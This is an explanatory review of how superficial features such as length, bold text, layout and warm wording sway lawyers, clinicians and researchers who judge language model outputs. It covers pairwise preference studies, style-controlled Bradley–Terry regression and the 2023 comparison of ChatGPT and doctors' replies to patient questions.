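# Superficial cues that sway domain experts judging language model outputs

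## What counts as a superficial cue, and how its effect is measured

Developers and researchers often ask domain experts to judge the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lawyers grade legal drafts, doctors grade medical advice, and scientists grade summaries of the literature in their field. These experts have professional training or long practice in the field an output is about, so they can catch faults that a lay reader would miss. But their grades may also depend on features that have little to do with those faults, such as the length of an answer or the confidence of its wording.

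For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers and gave them tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour. On some tasks, the lawyer picked the better of two drafts, both written by Claude Opus 4.6 under instructions to write at different levels of quality. A typical choice took just under two minutes. The lawyers picked the draft with the higher intended quality in about 67% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. But those drafts also tended to be longer, so a lawyer who just chose the longer one would often have looked like a good judge.

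### Raters, ratings and their uses

A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two answers to the same question. The lawyers also gave rubric ratings, which score one answer on one named criterion at a time. In everyday work the judgement is often simpler, as when a programmer accepts or rejects a piece of code. The usual measure of failure for such judgements is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct.

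Asking raters to score specific criteria does not stop their general impressions from affecting the scores. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, rightly marked these answers down for relevance. They also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the request. Education researchers call this influence of an overall impression on separate scores a halo effect.

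The ratings are mainly used to rank models on leaderboards and to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect pairwise preferences and train a reward model to imitate them. Given a question and an answer, the reward model returns a score, and it is trained to score the answers people chose above the ones they rejected. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. No person needs to look at these new answers. If raters preferred long answers, for whatever reason, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the language model. Developers also build rewards from rubric scores, which can pass on raters' preferences in the same way.

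Most comparisons of this sort use blinding, which means not telling the rater who or what wrote an answer. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a voting site that showed the names of the two models only after the vote. Blinding keeps a model's reputation out of the judgement, though a regular user may still recognise the model's style. It doesn't stop features of the text itself from influencing the rater.

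### The test, and why it depends on the question

A superficial cue is a feature of an answer that can change without changing the substance the rater has to judge. The test for any feature is to try changing it and see what else has to change.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took short answers about the health benefits of exercise and exaggerated one feature at a time. One answer named better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the rewrite put the same benefits in a numbered list. Layout is a superficial cue in this example because the information stayed the same. Their example for length is harder to classify, because the longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and a doctor could reasonably give credit for some of that. Vagueness, also on their list, is not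 a superficial cue. When a rewrite replaces a claim about visceral fat and diabetes risk with the remark that exercise "supports health", it removes information, and a rater who notices is judging substance.

Whether a feature is substance or a superficial cue depends on what is being judged. Warm wording is substance if a hospital wants to know which reply would comfort a frightened patient, but it is a cue if the hospital wants to know which reply gives the right dose, because the tone can change while the dose stays the same. A 2023 comparison of doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to patients asked for scores on both quality and empathy, so warmth was relevant to the empathy score but could also influence the quality score. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied votes by general users of Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government runs. After roughly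 sorting the requests by type, it found that answers with more code blocks, the boxes that set program code apart from prose, did better on coding requests and slightly worse on writing tasks.

When voters pick the better answer overall, they decide for themselves which qualities are superficial. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, quote a clinician who explained one vote with "Essentially a tie, but clearer formatting". That vote broke no rule, and it becomes a problem only when someone else treats it as evidence that the chosen answer was medically better.

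### Comparing answers as they come

The simplest and weakest way to measure a cue's effect is to count how often answers with that cue win, using answers as the models wrote them. On the site that Huang and colleagues ran, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The voters were people online and visitors to a conference on language models, and their questions were mostly on general subjects, so these results are weak evidence about experts in particular.

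It also leaves the reason for the preference open. Some of the short answers on that site barely answered the question. The lowest-ranked model's answers had a median length of 473 characters, and about a fifth were shorter than 150. Length and completeness were confounded because they varied together, so the count cannot separate their effects.

### Adding the cue to a statistical model

A regression tries to separate them by calculation. It usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a pile of pairwise choices into one strength score for each competitor. Add a term for style and the probability that answer A beats answer B becomes

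P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB + b·d)))

Here qA and qB are the strengths of the two language models, d is the difference in the cue between their answers (positive if A has more of it), and b is the weight of the cue. A computer searches for the strengths and weight that best fit all the votes. Without b·d, this is the plain Bradley–Terry model. Reward models in RLHF commonly use that form, with their scores for the two answers in place of qA and qB.

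In a hypothetical example, the two models are equally strong, so qA − qB = 0, with b = 0.4 and d = 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, so A gets about 60% of the votes. If B is instead stronger by 0.4, the two terms cancel and the votes split evenly.

Style control means adding such features to the model to estimate their effect on the choices, then ranking the competitors on the q scores alone. The aim, in the words of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), is to answer "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" The method came to public leaderboards with *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, a site where anyone can compare two anonymous models. LMSYS measured the difference in length as a proportion, (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), because 20 extra words matter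 more to a very short answer than to a long one. It put all the features on a common scale. The weight for length was 0.249, far above the weights for headers, lists and bold text. By the formula, an answer that is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the votes between equal models. Style control has been the default view of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, now at Arena.ai, since May 2025.

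Researchers have fitted the same kind of model to votes by specialists. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers to questions about scientific literature. Because bullet points and emoji are rare in scientific prose, the study had the language models write plain text and used another model to remove leftover formatting, so formatting could have little effect on the votes. Length still had a weight of 0.141. This is lower than on Chatbot Arena, but the questions and answers differed as well as the voters, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

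### Why the regression cannot settle the cause

Suppose that raters reward only useful content, and that whenever a model writes a longer answer than usual, the answer contains extra useful points worth 0.4 on the scale of the formula. Because the regression includes length but not useful points, it will give b = 0.4, the same estimate it would give if the extra length were all padding and raters rewarded it. Including the strength score q does not correct this, because q describes a model's general level, while the extra points belong to the particular answer.

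LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a hard question both longer and better. Arena later extended the regression to emotional tone and also warned that a positive tone may accompany a good answer.

Correlated features also make these effects hard to separate. Long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others are in the regression. In the French data, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the model included only formatting. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and measures of language, the figure for the same votes fell to 11.0%. Between equal models, that is a drop from about 55% of the votes to about 53%, though neither figure measures the causal effect of making words bold.

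If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better than the raw one with tests of ability that involve no human votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such tests. The ranking that controlled for formatting agreed slightly less well than the raw ranking with all seven, though the differences were small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence against style control, and it does not support treating an adjusted ranking as the true one.

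Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of length on their lawyers' judgments by changing it. They had the lower-quality draft in each pair rewritten from scratch so that the draft that had been longer was now the shorter one, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. If being longer helps the better draft as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for better drafts was associated with length. The researchers still decline to call this a bias, since covering edge cases in legal work takes space. The new draft may also differ from the old one in more than length.

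### Editing one feature at random

The strongest design avoids such assumptions. Experimenters take an answer, make a second version that differs in a single feature, and randomly assign each rater one of the two. The content is the same in both versions, and the two groups' raters and questions differ only by chance. If the gap between the groups' average scores is larger than chance would produce, it is the effect of the feature. One trial did this with peer reviews, which its organisers lengthened without adding useful content. Experimenters can also show raters both versions side by side in random order.

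To measure a cue's effect by editing text, the edit must change only that cue. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when that feature changes and all else stays fixed. They used reward models as judges and a language model to rewrite the text, but when told to change one feature, the language model also corrected spelling mistakes. To test this problem, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. They found a false effect both when they compared the original reviews with one another and when they compared each review with its rewrite. The false effect disappeared when they rewrote each review twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compared the two rewrites, because both had corrected spelling.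 With real reward models, simple comparisons of existing answers gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrites did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to prepare pairs of answers for people to judge. On average across their five features, answers with more of the feature got slightly fewer human votes (a correlation of −0.12). But in existing training data, when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a preference in natural answers can differ greatly from the effect of the feature itself. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that arenas try them.

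### Missed errors are a separate matter

The rate at which experts make mistakes does not by itself show whether style caused them. Three of the SciArena researchers reviewed a sample of votes from the scientific community and judged 12 of the 133 they felt able to assess, or 9%, to be wrong. Smooth writing may have misled those voters, but they may just as well have been in a hurry or outside their own subfield.

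Showing that style causes errors requires comparing false positive rates between styles. Suppose doctors accept 30 of 100 wrong answers in plain wording. If they also accept 30 when the same answers are worded confidently, the confident wording did not add to the errors. If they accept 45, it accounts for the additional 15. A cue can also have an effect without causing an error, as when it tips a choice between two correct answers.

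Hosking and colleagues came close to this comparison. They gave models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously and had crowdworkers mark the errors. Because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. But the crowdworkers were not experts, and the models wrote new answers for each tone, so the errors were not the same in both. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji instead gave crowdworkers and experts answers with deliberate flaws, so they knew what each rater should have caught.

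## Length and formatting

The clearest evidence that length alone can sway experts comes from a trial of padded peer reviews. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran it at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and reported it in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. Researchers review the papers submitted to the conference, and senior researchers called meta-reviewers oversee those reviews. In the trial, 334 reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers each judged the quality of one review. They could consult the paper, and the organisers chose papers close to the evaluators' own published work. None had handled that paper at the conference, so none had seen the original review.

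### Padding a text without adding to it

Goldberg and colleagues lengthened one review of each of ten papers by hand. They repeated the heading of a text box as its opening sentence, copied the reviewer's summary into other boxes, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions in words, and pasted in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755. Each evaluator received the short or the long version at random, and the organisers did not mention that they were studying length.

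On a 7-point scale of overall quality, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56. The researchers also report the effect as a tau of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.69. Tau is the share of pairs in which an evaluator who read the padded version of a review scored it higher than an evaluator who read the original, with each tie counted as half. It would be 0.5 if length made no difference.

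At the same conference, authors scored reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.41 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even when the reviews were similar in length and in the scores other people gave them. The effect of padding was about 40% as large.

The evaluators also scored four separate criteria on a 5-point scale. Coverage, meaning whether the review dealt with everything it should, rose the most, by 0.83. Constructiveness rose by 0.37, substantiation (how well the review supported its judgements) by 0.31, and understanding of the paper by 0.25. All four differences were statistically significant. Coverage probably rose most because a longer review looks more complete. The rise in substantiation is harder to justify, since repeating a summary gives a claim no extra support, and it may be another halo effect.

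Meta-reviewers raised their scores by 0.39 points and ordinary reviewers by 0.58, but the trial had too few meta-reviewers to tell whether they are harder to fool. Their tau was 0.61, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.71 that contains the reviewers' 0.65, and Goldberg and colleagues describe the two effects as similar.

The evaluators were volunteers, and they might have taken more care if a prize or penalty had depended on their scores. Each also saw only one version, whereas someone comparing the two side by side could easily have spotted the repetition.

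People wrote the padded reviews, so applying the result to language models is an inference. Models usually lengthen an answer with background, examples and caveats rather than repeated paragraphs. These additions read more smoothly than the trial's padding and are sometimes useful, so experts might be more easily swayed by a model's extra length, or have better reason to reward it. The trial also nearly tripled the length of the text, a larger difference than experts usually see between two model answers.

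### Clinicians' votes on MedArena

The gap was much smaller on MedArena, the site where Wu and colleagues collect clinicians' votes on model answers. A clinician enters a medical question, reads answers from two randomly chosen models, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences on 12 models. Most were doctors, and 62% had held a licence for at least five years. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15% longer than the median of 3,804 for the others. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of clinicians' votes, in which preferred answers also tended to be longer.

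Wu and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with five style features: length, bold text, lists, headers, and whether an answer cited sources. The table gives the weights for the first four. The last column applies the formula from the previous section to two equally strong models when one model's answer is one standard deviation higher on that feature and the same on the rest.

| Feature | Weight (95% interval) | Expected share of votes |
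|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 (0.297 to 1.008) | 65% |
| Length | 0.118 (−0.073 to 0.322) | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 (−0.057 to 0.219) | 52% |
| Lists | −0.399 (−0.751 to −0.053) | 40% |

Clinicians preferred longer answers, but the regression weight for length was small and its interval included zero. This can happen when longer answers also tend to have more bold text. The regression then relies on pairs in which the longer answer doesn't have more bold text, such as a long plain answer and a shorter one with some bold text. If clinicians usually prefer the answer with more bold text in those pairs, the regression assigns most of the weight to bold text and little to length.

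The strength scores also include part of the effect of length. Some of the higher-ranked models on MedArena wrote longer answers on average. When a model nearly always writes long answers and often wins, the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality, and it attributes most of the wins to the model's strength. The weight for length then depends mainly on how much a model's answers vary in length from one question to the next.

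Among clinicians, each additional standard deviation of bold text was associated with 88% higher odds of an answer winning, compared with 11% to 20% among general users of the French site Compar:IA. This may be partly because the clinicians were skimming. They spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers, while two typical answers total about 8,000 characters, or some 1,300 words, and would take about five minutes to read in full. Bold text helps a hurried reader find the main point, but it doesn't indicate whether that point is correct.

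Answers with more list items, by contrast, won significantly less often, with everything else equal. A few of the clinicians' comments fit this. One praised an answer for having "more information instead of just a list", and another found an answer unwieldy and wanted a brief one. But the negative weight may also come partly from how the researchers counted list items. They describe counting one wherever a hyphen or an asterisk came before a space. Models mark bold text by putting two asterisks on each side, so the end of a bold phrase would often count as a list item. Numbered lists would not count. If the researchers applied the rule literally, the measures of bold text and list items overlapped, and it would be unwise to conclude that clinicians dislike lists. Wu and colleagues had already found both features significant in April 2025, with about 1,200 preferences, but most of those votes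 are presumably in the later data too, so the two results are not independent.

Controlling for style made little difference to the ranking. The models' ratings with and without the control had a correlation of 0.96. One reason is that a model's rating shifts only if its answers consistently differ in style from its rivals'. Another is that the weights for bold text and lists have opposite signs. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both has a net advantage of 0.631 − 0.399 = 0.232, which would give it about 56% of the votes.

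Even so, a high correlation across so few models can hide sizeable changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third when the researchers controlled for style. Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the lowest-rated models, shrank from 257 points to 161. The margins of error on these ratings are mostly 40 to 65 points, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

### Is length a stand-in for detail?

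Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians may have a superficial liking for long answers, but that length adds little to their view of a model's quality once the regression includes other features. As support, they cite the comments that clinicians left with 153 of the 1,571 votes, which a language model sorted by topic. About a third of the comments were about depth and detail, and about a fifth were about accuracy. Since length had no significant weight in the regression, the researchers infer that clinicians mean something more specific by "detail" than more text.

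The regression is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The interval for length runs from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes both zero and 0.249, the weight that LMSYS found among the general public on Chatbot Arena. Clinicians could be as drawn to length as the general public, and 1,571 votes would not be enough to show it.

The comments do not settle the question either, because people can sincerely report detail that is not there. In the NeurIPS trial, padding raised the coverage score more than any other. If the evaluators had been asked to explain their scores, many would probably have called the padded review more thorough. The clinicians who wrote comments may also differ from the large majority who did not.

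Research on scientific answers better supports the idea that length is a proxy for detail. *ResearchQA* (2025) used checklists drawn from survey articles to score how much of the relevant material an answer covered. Coverage rose with length up to about 2,000 words and then levelled off, at 85% for one of the systems tested. A reader who wants a complete answer therefore has some reason to expect more from a long one. But the checklists only give credit for what is present, so padding would not lower an answer's score.

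*OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) tested the effect of length on experts by shortening model answers. The OpenScholar system searches scientific papers and writes answers with citations. Sixteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers compared its answers with ones written by other researchers. Answers from the version built on GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, and the experts preferred them or called a tie about 77% of the time. Asai and colleagues then had GPT-4o shorten the system's answers to 50 randomly chosen questions to about 333 words, close to the human average. The experts still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie on 75% of the questions.

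This suggests that the system did not beat the human authors just by writing more. The shortened answers even scored 4.6 out of 5 for coverage, against 4.38 for the full-length ones, though on a smaller set of questions. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of length. The 75% also combines wins with ties, and some outright wins may have become ties when the answers were shortened. A summary may also be better organised than the original, so the comparison does not isolate length. In their comments, experts often asked for more detail in both the shortened answers and the human ones.

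In the lawyers' experiment described earlier, by contrast, length was associated with about two thirds of their preference for the better draft. The results may differ because Asai and colleagues made the lengths roughly equal, while the legal study made the weaker draft longer. An expert may be able to recognise the better of two equally long answers but still be misled when the worse one looks more thorough.

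Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic about researchers. They compare length's weight of 0.141 on SciArena with its weight of 0.33 on Search Arena, where general users judge answers that draw on web searches. By the formula, an answer one standard deviation longer would get about 54% of researchers' votes and 58% of general users' votes. The researchers in the first phase were all graduate students who had published at least two papers, so the SciArena figures may not apply to senior scientists.

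When these students judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes are reliable. The consistency rules out passing whims, but a lasting preference for long answers would also produce it. Agreement between two students averaged 82%, but this could also be because both responded to the same cue.

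Researchers sometimes prefer shorter answers. Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to try SciArena alongside commercial tools that write long research reports. The reports sometimes contained more useful information on open-ended questions, but one participant found them too long for simple questions, and another preferred SciArena when looking for only two or three key papers.

### Layout in finished professional work

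The clinicians on MedArena often voted within a minute, which might explain why bold text influenced their votes so much. Professionals who take far longer also care about layout. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had models do 220 tasks from 44 occupations and produce the kind of files a client or manager would expect, such as slide decks, spreadsheets and reports. Experts from the relevant occupation compared these files with a human professional's work without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

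Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly strong on appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Claude led on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, where layout is part of the job, and GPT-5 led on plain text. The tasks behind these files also differed, as did the tools the models had, so the overall result doesn't establish that the experts put appearance above correctness.

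Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' written explanations of their choices by topic. Of the four models they analysed, three lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting faults.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 a long set of instructions to turn each page into an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and fix what it found. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring faults fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Layout probably accounts for some of the gain, but the instructions also told the model to check its work for correctness, compare it with the request and avoid wordiness. The researchers also changed the surrounding software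 to let the model make several attempts and choose the best, so the gain does not measure how much experts care about formatting.

Many of these faults would not count as superficial cues, because they make the work harder to use. If text runs off the edge of a slide, for example, the audience cannot read it. But when a plain deck is already readable, a more attractive design is a superficial cue, because it does not make the figures more accurate. The experts ranked the work as a whole, so their choices combine preferences for usability and for appearance.

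Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at GPT-5's losing work. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good as the human's, and about 29% of the verdicts were that it was bad or worse. The researchers did not break these verdicts down by the reason for the loss, so it is unclear how much of the work that lost because of its formatting was still good enough for a client to use.

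Style may also have revealed which model had done the work. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the writing as it was. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

### Length and missed errors

There is little evidence on whether longer answers make experts miss more mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. Each question came with a GPT-5 explanation of 42 to 150 words, and seven of the explanations ended in a wrong conclusion that the researchers had planted. The professionals had to judge whether the model was right.

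Participants accepted the wrong conclusion in an estimated 75% of cases when the explanation was short, 46% when it was of medium length and 69% when it was long. This does not look like a simple tendency to trust longer text. But each question came with only one explanation, so the figure for each length is based on just a few questions, and the errors in the medium-length explanations may have been easier to spot. The participants worked in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare, but the questions tested general reasoning, so the participants were not judging as domain experts.

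## Warmth in answers to patients

Soon after ChatGPT's release, health researchers compared its answers to patients' questions with doctors' answers. Health professionals judged the chatbot's answers better and far more empathetic. The result made headlines, and several later studies copied the method. The study also illustrates how hard it is to separate warmth from length and useful content.

### The 2023 comparison

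In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions that verified doctors had answered in October 2022 on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can ask for medical advice. Health professionals answer there as volunteers, and moderators check their credentials. In December 2022, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply.

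Five health professionals from fields such as paediatrics, oncology and infectious disease judged the answers, with three assigned to each question. They saw the patient's question and both answers in random order, with revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They chose the better answer, then scored each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its "empathy or bedside manner".

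Of the 585 choices, 78.6% went to ChatGPT, with a 95% confidence interval of 75.0% to 81.8%. It was also ahead on both scores:

| | ChatGPT | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |
| Average quality score | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy score | 3.65 | 2.15 |
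| Empathetic or very empathetic answers | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The answers differed in several ways at once. One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and asked about the risk of going blind. The doctor replied in three short sentences that the patient would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call Poison Control. ChatGPT first said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, described the symptoms that would need urgent care, and said blindness was unlikely. All three raters chose ChatGPT's answer, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the doctor's 2.33. But the rinsing instructions are medical content, and a rater could reasonably have preferred the answer for those alone.

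In another case, the raters preferred the answer they had scored lower for quality. A runner had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The doctor who replied listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The raters gave this answer 4.67 for quality and ChatGPT's 4.33, yet all three chose ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's empathy score was again twice the doctor's, so warmth may have swayed the raters, though ChatGPT also explained concussion and advised rest.

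For a question about a lingering cough, two of the three raters chose the doctor's brief reply, which suggested mild asthma and a trial of an inhaler. ChatGPT's average scores were slightly higher for both quality and empathy, but its advice was more general.

Quality and empathy scores had a correlation of 0.59 across the doctors' answers and 0.32 across ChatGPT's. A halo effect would produce such a pattern, but a doctor who takes more time over an answer may well be both kinder and more thorough.

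### Problems with the comparison

The raters did not separately check the answers for accuracy. They could take errors into account in the quality score, but nobody asked them to look for false or invented information. The study therefore can't show whether warm or detailed answers led them to overlook mistakes.

The study's blinding was also weak. The physician Robert Shmerling pointed out in Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* that chatbots don't always sound human and that ChatGPT's answers were much longer, so the raters could probably guess the source of at least some answers. The raters were also coauthors, and although they did not know the early results, they may have had expectations about how a chatbot would do.

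The doctors were volunteers answering strangers on a forum, without access to their medical records. A quarter of their answers were 17 words or shorter, which left little room for sympathy or explanation. The study compared ChatGPT's answers with these forum answers, which may be very different from what the doctors would write to their own patients.

Length is the hardest problem. Harvard Health notes that a more detailed answer can suggest patience or concern, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have mistaken length for empathy. The trial of padded peer reviews showed that extra length alone can raise experts' scores, though in another field.

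To see how much length mattered, Ayers and colleagues looked separately at questions where doctors had written longer answers. ChatGPT's share of the choices fell from 78.6% to 71.4% when the doctor's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% (interval 54.0% to 69.3%) when it was in the longest quarter. Doctors' longer answers also scored higher for quality and empathy, but still below ChatGPT's.

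This helps less than it seems to, because the longest quarter of the doctors' answers started at only 62 words. The reported average and quartiles imply that answers in that quarter averaged at most about 175 words, and probably well below that, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. The analysis shows that ChatGPT kept its lead over doctors who wrote a paragraph instead of a line or two, but not that it would have won at equal length. Shortening ChatGPT's answers, as the OpenScholar researchers did with scientific ones, would have been a better test.

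The fall from 78.6% to 62.0% doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Doctors who wrote more probably also gave more advice and showed more concern, and the raters may have been rewarding the advice and concern.

### The wording that reads as warmth

Psychologists later used some of the same answers to find out what made ChatGPT's seem more empathetic. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) asked trained student assistants to code the wording of 65 of the 195 pairs. The assistants did not know who had written the answers or that a chatbot was involved. They scored 13 features on a three-point scale, from not present to very present.

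Some of the largest differences were in signs of time and attention. The doctors' answers seemed much more hurried, averaging 2.42 against 1.11 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT scored higher for active listening, meaning responding to the details of the patient's message (2.41 against 1.56), for collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and for encouraging the patient to follow up (2.71 against 1.61).

Differences in openly sympathetic language were smaller. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation, such as telling patients that their worry is understandable (1.81 against 1.19), somewhat more reassurance (1.75 against 1.46), and slightly more praise for seeking help. Much of the perceived warmth in these answers may therefore be an impression that the writer read the question carefully and was in no rush.

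That impression is hard to separate from length. The coders considered how often a feature appeared as well as how strong it was, and an answer four times as long has more room for every feature. ChatGPT's answers, which seemed warmer, also contained more biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51).

Ruben and colleagues then asked 1,454 members of the US public to imagine being the patient and rate one answer each. Like the professionals, these lay raters found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic. The researchers told some of them the true source and others the wrong one. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when people believed a doctor had written them and 3.30 when they believed a chatbot had. The doctors' answers averaged 2.58 and 2.33. Believing that a doctor wrote the answer therefore raised ratings by about 0.3 points, while ChatGPT's answers scored about 1 point higher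 than the doctors' under either belief.

The coded features accounted for 62% of the variation in the lay raters' empathy scores for doctors' answers, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. The researchers did not run this analysis on the clinicians' scores, so it is unclear whether professionals respond to the same wording. Clinicians might discount stock phrases of sympathy, or give more credit for clear advice about next steps. *Empathy AI in healthcare* recommends such advice as a way to show empathy, arguing that patients feel cared for when someone deals directly with their problem.

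Openly emotional sentences may make up only a small part of a chatbot's answer. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026), two coders classified each sentence in answers to 100 health questions. The answers came from doctors on a paid advice site, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neutral, factual sentences were the most common type in all 100 of the doctors' answers and in 99 of each chatbot's.

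The chatbots expressed a wider range of emotions than the doctors, though not all were comforting. Fear ranked as the second most common emotion more often in Gemini's answers than in the doctors', and hope ranked second less often in ChatGPT's answers than in the doctors'. The coders counted warnings about danger as fear, so a careful answer could score highly for fear.

The doctors on this site wrote 194 words on average, nearly four times as many as those on Reddit, which supports the objection that the Reddit answers were unusually brief. But ChatGPT still averaged 477 words and Gemini 889. Burns and colleagues did not ask anyone which answers they preferred.

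None of the comparisons of doctors and chatbots described here changed only the tone, for example by adding a sentence of sympathy to the doctor's reply about the bleach, so none measured the effect of warmth itself.

### Later studies in which professionals preferred the chatbot

Some later studies addressed particular weaknesses of the first. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 doctors from several parts of the world instead of using the researchers as raters. The questions again came from AskDocs. For each of three questions, each doctor ranked an answer by a verified doctor, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta AI.

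Raters ranked GPT-4's answer above the human doctor's in 118 of 150 comparisons, or about 79%, almost the same share as in 2023. More than half of them had practised for less than five years, but the nine with more than 15 years of practice also tended to put the human answers last.

Brooks and colleagues selected the human answers from recent ones that were highly rated on the forum, so careless replies are unlikely to explain the whole result, though these were still volunteers' answers to strangers. The raters ranked the answers by how appropriately each one answered the question and did not score empathy separately. The survey therefore supports the finding that doctors prefer chatbot answers, but provides little evidence on whether warmth is the reason. Brooks and colleagues suggest that fluency, organisation and formatting may also have helped.

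*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used specialists instead of forum volunteers. Six senior diabetes doctors in the UK wrote answers to questions about 12 cases, each with real glucose readings and an invented patient. The questions ranged from what the readings meant to how to cope with frustration or fear of low blood sugar. A system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions using passages from diabetes guidelines and patient leaflets. The doctors then rated the system's answers and one another's, and each answer received three ratings.

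On a 5-point scale, the system averaged 4.37 overall and the specialists 3.58. The gap was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points, followed by actionability (how clear and practical the next steps were), at 0.99. The gap was 0.56 for clinical accuracy and 0.50 for following guidelines.

The researchers told the system to be empathetic and non-judgemental, and a diabetes specialist gave feedback on its tone during development. The researchers asked the doctors only to write as they normally would to a patient. So the gap in empathy partly reflects different instructions, and the doctors might have written more warmly if they had received the same request.

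The system's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 73, although the researchers had suggested that the doctors write 150 to 250. In a regression, length was not significantly associated with overall quality. Among the doctors' answers, empathy scores were about 0.24 points lower for every 100 extra words. These results are evidence against the idea that clinicians simply mistake length for warmth.

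The regression result is not strong evidence, because the six doctors' average answer lengths ranged from 40 to 191 words. If the wordiest doctor also had a drier style, the regression could attribute the effect of that style to length. The two sources also produced few answers of similar length, so the comparison relied on the regression's assumptions.

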